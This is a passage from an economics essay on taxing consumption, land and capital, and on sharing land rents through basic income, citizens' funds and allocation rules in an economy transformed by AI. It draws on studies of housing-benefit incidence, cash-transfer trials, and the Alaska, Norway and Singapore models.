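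Economists have also argued for decades that taxing yachts more heavily than food is a less efficient way to help the poor than a progressive tax on earnings. Korinek and Lockwood point out that this argument depends on governments being able to raise money from earnings. They conclude that taxing goods at different rates becomes more useful as labor becomes less important, although their reasons are tax evasion and untaxed time at home, not status.

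Past attempts to tax status spending were not encouraging. In 1991 the United States introduced a 10 percent tax on the part of a boat's price above $100,000. Boat sales fell and boatyards laid off workers, though a recession was partly to blame, and Congress repealed the tax in 1993. A tax on all spending would be harder to avoid by switching to another luxury. India taxed personal spending in two short periods between 1958 and 1966, on the advice of the economist Nicholas Kaldor, but raised very little money because few households had to pay and it was hard to check what people had spent. Electronic payments and bank reports would make that easier today, but rich people could still spend abroad or charge private luxuries to their companies.

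A spending tax also leaves some contests untouched. Parents who can't afford as many tutors can spend more of their own time, or their children's, on preparing for admissions tests. And because the tax exempts savings, people who compete by owning the most wealth pay nothing on that wealth.

Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme version of this, in which a few owners who already consume all they want reinvest nearly everything that AI earns. A consumption tax can't reach the reinvested money, so the government has to tax the capital, even though that slows growth. A higher rate raises more revenue now but leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent of the capital per year. If people are less willing to put off consumption in exchange for growth, and the capital grows by 20 percent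 a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent.

Frank's tax could also raise land prices. People who spend less on cars and parties have more to invest, and some would buy land, which counts as saving if the tax exempts all purchases of assets. Frank's tax would therefore work better alongside a land tax.

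## Sharing the proceeds and the scarce things

A government that taxes land or spending can pay the money back to everyone as a basic income, a regular payment with no conditions. A common objection is that landlords would take it. If every tenant in a city has 1,000 more a month, the argument goes, every landlord can charge 1,000 more.

That would be true only if tenants wanted nothing but housing. Suppose every household in a city earns 4,000 a month and always spends 30 percent of its income on housing, and nobody builds or improves homes. If each household receives another 1,000 a month from outside the city, its housing budget rises from 1,200 to 1,500, so landlords collect 300 of the 1,000. If builders instead add 1 percent more housing for each 1 percent rise in rents, the rent on an unchanged home goes up by only about 140.

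Incidence is economists' term for who ends up gaining from a payment or bearing a tax, regardless of who receives or pays it first. Most of the evidence on rents comes from aid that depends on the rent, and landlords have sometimes taken far more than 30 percent of that aid.

### Aid tied to the rent

Britain pays housing benefit to low-income tenants, up to a limit that depends on area and household size. In 1996 and 1997 the government lowered the limit for new claimants only. Gibbons and Manning (2006), in *The incidence of UK housing benefit*, compared their rents with those of existing claimants. Benefits fell by 10 to 15 percent and rents by 6 to 11 percent, with no sign that the new claimants had settled for worse homes. Landlords therefore bore between 60 percent and two-thirds of the cut.

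When the government cut the benefit again in 2011 and 2012, landlords lost little. Brewer, Browne and colleagues (2019), in *The curious incidence of rent subsidies*, followed nearly 240,000 claimants. The month of each claimant's cut depended mostly on when the claim had begun, so they could compare tenants who had already lost money with similar tenants who were about to. The average claimant lost £8.31 a week and paid £0.73 less in rent, so tenants bore about 90 percent of the cut. Given the margin of error, landlords could have borne anywhere from none of it to a quarter.

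Rents might also have been falling for the tenants still waiting, which would hide part of the landlords' loss. To check this, Brewer and colleagues compared new claimants before and after April 2011, when the new rules began applying to nearly all new claimants at once. They found that tenants bore 95 percent of the loss. This comparison would detect a sudden market-wide drop in rents, but not one that took several years.

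The cut in the 1990s affected claimants whose rents were high for their household size. The later one affected almost everybody, but it was deepest for three groups whose limits had been generous: very large families, people in central London, and single people aged 25 to 34, whose limit fell from the rent of a flat to that of a room in a shared house. Tenants in these groups bore less than two-thirds of the loss. A tenant with more space than she needs can move somewhere smaller if her landlord doesn't lower the rent, but a tenant already in the cheapest flat she can accept can't credibly threaten to leave.

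French landlords seem to have gained the most. Fack's *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?* (2006) finds that after a reform in the early 1990s extended benefits to many more people, each extra euro of benefit raised new claimants' rents by 78 cents. Fack attributes this to a housing stock that hardly grew while students used the money to leave their parents' homes. Ferey (2018) reports that French studies put the landlords' share at 50 to 80 percent, and attributes this to the rule that benefits rise with rent. According to *Housing benefits*, by the French policy institute IPP, landlords can also easily identify some claimants, especially students. In Jerusalem, landlords captured about four-fifths of a housing grant for students.

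A short formula accounts for much of this spread. If a subsidy covers a small, fixed percentage of every tenant's rent, then

landlords' share = d / (d + s)

where d is the percentage by which tenants cut back on housing when rents rise 1 percent, and s is the housing supply elasticity. If d is 0.7 and s is 0.2, landlords get 78 percent. If builders respond ten times as strongly, so that s is 2, landlords get 26 percent. If tenants need the homes they have and d is only 0.1, landlords get 9 percent even when s is 1. These inputs are illustrative, but they cover the range from Fack's estimate to that of Brewer and colleagues.

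American housing vouchers go further and remove the tenant's incentive to look for a lower rent. The tenant pays about 30 percent of her income, and the government pays the rest of the rent up to a ceiling. If her income and the ceiling are both $1,000 a month, she pays $300 whether the landlord charges $900 or $1,000.

Collinson and Ganong (2018), in *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?*, studied what happened in 2005, when new census figures replaced outdated estimates of local rents and voucher rent ceilings jumped up or down across the country. Each extra dollar on the ceiling raised voucher tenants' rents by 46 cents over six years and the quality of their homes and neighborhoods by 5 cents. An earlier increase in 39 metropolitan areas raised rents by 47 cents per dollar. The landlords' gain isn't land rent in Ricardo's sense, because a landlord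 could collect it even on a street full of empty flats. Local officials are supposed to reject unreasonable rents, which may be why landlords didn't get more.

In 2011 the Dallas area replaced its single voucher ceiling with one for each ZIP code, higher in expensive places and lower in cheap ones. Compared with tenants in neighboring Fort Worth, voucher holders who signed new leases moved to clearly better neighborhoods, as measured by crime, school results, poverty and unemployment. The change cost the government nothing overall, because lower payments in cheap areas offset the higher ones. It created no new homes in the better neighborhoods, so other tenants presumably had to live elsewhere.

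### What people do with plain cash

A tenant who receives cash keeps what she saves by finding a cheaper flat, so she has a reason to bargain. She also has other uses for the money. Inclusive Economy Lab's *Policymakers' Report* (2025) reviews three recent American trials. The largest, the OpenResearch Unconditional Cash Study, paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The first group spent $310 a month more than the second, including $52 more on rent. OpenResearch's *Housing Access and Retention* reports that the first group was also 4.2 percentage points more likely to pay for housing at all, so some of the $52 came from people who had been living rent free, perhaps with their parents, and not from higher rents for the same homes. In another of the trials, mothers who received $333 a month spent no more on rent than mothers who received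 $20.

Community Impact's *Austin families given $1,000 a month spent most of it on housing* (2024) seems to contradict this. It reports an evaluation of a year-long program for 135 households, which found that they spent most of the money on housing. But a family that pays $1,200 a month in rent both before and during the program can truthfully say that it spent the $1,000 on rent, even though the payment freed $1,000 of its wages for other things. Incidence depends on how much more people spend on rent than they would have without the payments.

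None of these trials can measure what a basic income paid to everyone would do to rents. Cook County, which includes Chicago, paid $500 a month to 3,250 residents, fewer than one in a thousand. Landlords don't raise rents across a city for so few people, and they can't easily tell who receives the money. If everyone received it, tenants would bid against each other for the same homes, as in the city where households spend 30 percent of their income on housing. The trials can help replace that assumed 30 percent with a measured figure, which so far looks much lower.

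An experiment in western Kenya came closer to testing whole markets. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) examines one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households, in villages chosen at random from a group of 653. The payments amounted to over 15 percent of the area's yearly output, but consumer prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average. Households that received nothing also spent more, mainly because their wages rose. Each dollar of aid raised local output by roughly $2.50, although this estimate is imprecise.

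Land prices may have behaved differently. People estimated that an acre would sell for 9 to 14 percent more, but the figures vary too much to rule out no effect, and land rents did not change significantly. Village shops and workshops could probably serve more customers at little extra cost, whereas a city with no empty flats can't house more tenants quickly.

Some American cities are trying to help low-income renters with housing costs by giving them cash instead of vouchers. Philadelphia has made monthly payments to such renters on prepaid cards since 2022. WHYY's *A Philly cash assistance program is proving successful* reports that their housing became "dramatically" more stable. Since these tenants pay the rent themselves, landlords should find it harder to overcharge them than to overcharge voucher holders, but the payments still increase competition for housing wherever builders can't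 add homes.

### Where the money comes from

The Kenyan payments came from foreign donors. A national basic income would come mostly from taxes, so taxpayers would have less to spend on housing while recipients had more. Song works out the net effect on the price of a scarce good such as land. Moving money from one person to another raises the price only if the recipient spends more of an extra dollar on the good than the payer would have spent. For a small transfer:

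rise in total land rent = amount moved × (r − p) / (1 − o)

Here r, p and o are the fractions of an extra dollar that recipients, payers and landowners spend on land. Suppose the government moves $1,000 from people who would spend 10 percent of it on land to people who spend 30 percent, and the payers own all the land. Spending on land first rises by $200. The landowners then spend a tenth of the extra rent on land, and so on, which brings the total rise to about $222. The payers get about $222 of their $1,000 back as rent. If both groups spent the same fraction on land, rents wouldn't change, and if recipients spent less, rents would fall.

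Whether r exceeds p in any real country is unknown. Poor households spend a large part of their budgets on housing, but the rule depends on how they spend an additional dollar. Recipients in the American trial spent about five cents of it on rent. The payers could plausibly spend less than that in an economy where a few owners reinvest nearly everything their machines earn. In that case p would be close to zero, and almost any spending on rent by recipients would push rents up. A land tax would collect part of the increase.

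Song's model also has a single kind of land, but rich and poor people mostly live in different places. A transfer can raise rents in cheap districts and lower them in expensive ones while leaving the average unchanged. Recipients would then lose part of the money to higher rents, even though landlords as a group gained nothing. They would lose less if the cheap districts allowed new building.

Governments can also give people goods instead of money. Where machines can make more of a good, cash leaves each recipient at least as satisfied as free provision of the same cost, because she could buy the good with the cash. But cash doesn't guarantee that she has a minimum amount of the good, since she may spend it on a better-located home. In Song's simulation, free provision raised the smallest amount of the automated good that anyone had from 2 units to 5, but people were on the whole less satisfied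 than with cash.

Housing is partly different because direct provision can add to the supply. Local Housing Solutions' *Cash assistance for housing* notes that giving people goods can lower prices during a shortage. If a city builds 1,000 flats, tenants have more to choose from, whereas giving the same money to 1,000 tenants as cash adds bidders for the existing flats.

### Owning a part of the land

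Rent paid by one person is income for another, so a person's access to land depends on what she owns as well as on what she earns. After people have bought the automated goods they want, Song's model gives each person's share of the scarce good as a weighted average:

share of the scarce good = (1 − w) × share of purchasing power + w × share of ownership

Purchasing power is the money a person has left from sources other than land, and w is the fraction of all leftover money that people spend on the scarce good. If w is 0.3, someone with an average amount of land and no other income can afford only 30 percent as much land as the average person. So dividing the country's land equally would not give people without wages or shares an equal chance at good locations.

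It could even widen the gaps. Suppose w is one half, and Anna has 80 percent of the purchasing power and Ben 20 percent:

| Who owned the land at first | Anna's and Ben's shares of the scarce good at first | After dividing the land equally |
|---|---|---|
| Anna 80%, Ben 20% | 80% and 20% | 65% and 35% |
| Anna 20%, Ben 80% | 50% and 50% | 65% and 35% |

In the second row, Ben's land had made up for his low income, and the reform takes away part of that land. Song simulated the same thing with 200 people. When those with the most purchasing power also owned the most land, dividing the land equally lowered the Gini coefficient for access from 0.2345 to 0.1173. When the order of ownership was exactly reversed, equal division raised the coefficient from 0 to 0.1173. Both cases end at 0.1173 because people differ only in purchasing power once they all own the same amount of land.

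Most countries are closer to the top row, since richer households usually own more valuable land. But a retired couple with a small pension and a house in an expensive city resembles Ben in the bottom row. A government that taxed land and paid everyone the same amount from the proceeds would narrow the gaps overall but leave that couple with less. The government would need records that link each household's income to its land to count such couples, and many countries don't have them.

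### Citizens' funds and Singapore's land

Alaska has shared income from a scarce resource since 1982. The state puts part of its oil royalties into a fund, now worth more than $80 billion, and pays every resident, including children, the same dividend each year, which was $1,000 in 2025. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states and found no drop in employment, although more people worked part time.

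An Alaskan can't sell her claim on the fund, and she loses it if she leaves. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, point out that paying only residents gives outsiders a reason to move in. If an attractive city paid a generous dividend, newcomers would bid up rents until living there was no better than living elsewhere. This probably doesn't matter much in Alaska, where the dividend is small and the winters are long, but the argument favors national funds over local ones. An Alaskan's claim is also weaker than a shareholder's. Since 2016, governors and legislators have repeatedly paid out less than the original formula would have given.

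Norway's much larger oil fund pays no dividends to individuals. Each year the government may spend about 3 percent of the fund's value, which is its expected return after inflation, through the ordinary budget. That comes to more than $9,000 per citizen, mostly as public services. The fund invests only abroad, partly to keep the Norwegian economy from overheating, so it doesn't bid for Norwegian land itself.

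Singapore shares the land more directly. The state owns about 90 percent of it, much of which it bought cheaply under a compulsory purchase law of 1966. A public agency, the Housing and Development Board, builds the flats where nearly four-fifths of residents live, and sells most of them below market price on 99-year leases. When a lease runs out, the site returns to the state. The government also auctions leases to private developers and adds the proceeds to its reserves. Returns on those reserves now pay for about a fifth of its budget.

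Singapore hasn't removed the rent that comes from a good address. Buyers of new flats enter a ballot and may resell at the market price after five years, or ten in the best locations under newer rules. A family that wins a flat near the center can collect a large gain from the next buyer. Other countries would also find the system expensive to copy, because Singapore bought its land before the boom and often for less than the market price. A government buying land today would pay a price that already includes the rents buyers expect.

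### Altman's fund

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed taxing companies and land, which he expected to hold most of the wealth in an automated economy. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in dollars. Every American adult would receive an equal part of the shares and the dollars. In Song's formula, the shares would add to people's purchasing power, while the land tax would in effect spread ownership of the land.

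Altman prefers a tax in shares because companies can disguise, postpone or move their profits. Under this tax, a founder who never sold a share would keep about half of the original stake after 27 years. Recipients could sell their shares, and those who had to sell each year to pay the rent would have had the money but would own no more of the economy than before. A fund that kept the shares and paid out only the returns, as Norway's does, would prevent these sales but give citizens less freedom.

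Altman calculated that if the value of American companies and land doubled within ten years, each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year. He assumed that land would be worth $60 trillion before the tax and that the tax would lower its value by 15 percent. If interest rates are 4 points above rent growth, the price formula shows that a 2.5 percent land tax would lower land values by 38 percent. Land would then provide about $3,700 per adult instead of Altman's $5,100. The company tax would also discourage investment, as other taxes on capital do.

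AI profits alone might one day cover a basic income. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that $1,000 a month for every American adult costs about 11 percent of national output. AI profits could cover this without new taxes or new jobs only if AI made the automated part of the economy five to six times as productive as it was before AI. If the government's share of AI profits rose from 15 to 33 percent, three times would be enough.

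The threshold also falls if only a few firms sell AI, because those firms earn larger profits. This is a poor reason to tolerate a monopoly, since its customers would pay for those profits through higher prices and the basic income would partly return their own money. Nayebi's model contains no land, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the basic income would end up in rents.

### Dividing what nobody can multiply

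However a society shares its income, it still has to decide who gets scarce things such as a flat by the park. It can sell them to the highest bidder or allocate them by queue, lottery or a points system.

*Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity to Those Who Need It Most?* (Martin Weitzman, 1977) compares selling a good with rationing it equally, judging each by how far it leaves people from the amount that fits their needs. Suppose four households share 40 days a year at a small beach. Two are keen and should ideally get 12 days each, and the other two 8. Equal rations of 10 miss the ideal by 2 days for everyone. If the days are for sale and one household of each kind is rich, the rich households each buy 3 days more than their ideal and the poor ones 3 fewer, so rations do better. If the ideals are instead 15 and 5 days, rations miss by 5 and selling still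 misses by 3, so selling does better. The more needs differ and the less incomes do, the better selling works compared with rationing.

Weitzman's comparison leaves out what the seller does with the money. Suppose a city can let 100 seaside flats by lottery for 400 a month each, or auction them for 1,000. The auction raises an extra 60,000 a month, enough to give each of 5,000 applicants 12. The lottery gives 100 applicants a benefit worth 600 a month each and the others nothing.

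Mohammad Akbarpour, Piotr Dworczak and Scott Kominers, in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (2024), analyze the choice between auctions and cheap or free allocation for a government that can't see who is poor but can learn something from what people are willing to pay. Auctions are best if the revenue can reach the people who need it most. Cheap or free allocation can be better if a low bid is a strong sign of hardship and the revenue would mostly go to others. A mixture can be best. If some flats are guaranteed to buyers at a high price and the rest are offered cheaply by lottery, people short of money will tend to choose the lottery. A working basic income weakens the case for lotteries because it lets the government pass auction revenue on to everyone.

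Queues waste people's time, though they look fair because everyone's day has 24 hours. If 100 people each wait four hours for a pass, they lose 400 hours that nobody else gains. Long waiting lists can still direct things to people with few alternatives. Daniel Waldinger's *Targeting In-Kind Transfers through Market Design* (2021) studies public housing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where applicants choose which developments to wait for. If they had to take whatever came up, more of the flats would go to the neediest, who accept almost anything, but tenants would value the flats over 30 percent less.

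A lottery wastes no time, and it also lets researchers estimate what a coveted place is worth, because the winners and losers are otherwise similar. Julie Cullen, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt compared the two groups in Chicago's high schools in *The Effect of School Choice on Participants* (2006). Winners went to schools with stronger pupils and reported fewer arrests, but they did no better on most academic measures. Part of what families had been competing for therefore did little for their children's academic results.

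Changing the rule for allocating a scarce good can also move the competition for it elsewhere. In 1997, Oslo stopped admitting pupils to high schools by address and let them apply to any school, with admission based on grades. Stephen Machin and Kjell Salvanes found that the link between a school's results and nearby house prices weakened by more than half. The change reduced landowners' rents but gave families a reason to buy tutoring. A lottery for places at popular schools would have removed the premium on the address without rewarding extra tutoring.

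In Song's version of a points system, everyone gets points they can't sell and receives the scarce good in proportion to the points they spend. If everyone gets the same number of points, everyone gets the same amount of the good, including people who hardly want it. Giving more points to those who report greater need would encourage people to exaggerate. In a simulation of 500 people, equal points did better than a market even when wealth and ownership of the scarce good were unrelated. The market did better only when the scarce good belonged mostly to people with little other wealth.

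Points are more useful when there are several scarce goods, because a person who doesn't care for beaches can save hers for concerts. Feeding America, a network of American food banks, has used such a system since 2005. Its food banks bid for truckloads of donated food with an internal currency, and those in poorer areas receive more currency. Canice Prendergast's *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) describes the change from the old system, in which each food bank waited its turn and took what it was offered.

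### Paying people to work

Some writers who expect machines to do most work would make a basic income depend on community service or a job. In the model of Korinek and Juelfs, this is justified only if people would otherwise work too little by their own lights or by their neighbors'. The right subsidy for a person's work is

subsidy = benefit to others + benefit to the worker that she overlooks

with both measured in money and neither counting her pay. If a day at the library desk is worth 20 to the neighborhood in company and trust, and gives the librarian 15 worth of structure that she would not notice until she had lost it, the government should add 35 a day. The sum can also be negative. Commuters slow each other down, and people who work long hours to outrank their colleagues impose a loss on them, so some work should be taxed.

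Korinek and Juelfs doubt that governments could agree on these amounts. People disagree about what work is good for, and conditional benefits let some people impose their view on the rest. Losing a job damages health, families and children's schooling, which seems to favor subsidies, but people on average become happier when they retire. Retired people believe they have earned their leisure, and there are customs and clubs to fill it. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that subsidized jobs may help during a transition, but that in the long run it would be better to find other sources of company and purpose and pay the income without conditions. They would start it small and tie it to the part of national income that doesn't come from work, so that it would grow automatically if machines replaced workers.

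The trials give some idea of how people would respond. Recipients of $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and the other adults in their households cut back by about as much. The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026), on a two-year program in California, reports that both groups worked similar total hours, but recipients did less full-time and more part-time work. Economists usually count lost work as a cost of redistribution. Korinek and Juelfs see no loss when someone leaves a job she kept only because she needed the money, although the taxes that pay for the income may still do harm.

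Requiring people to work for their income would also affect rents. Someone with a subsidized job in the city center must keep paying for a home within commuting distance, while someone with an unconditional income can move to a town with empty houses, as many pensioners already do.
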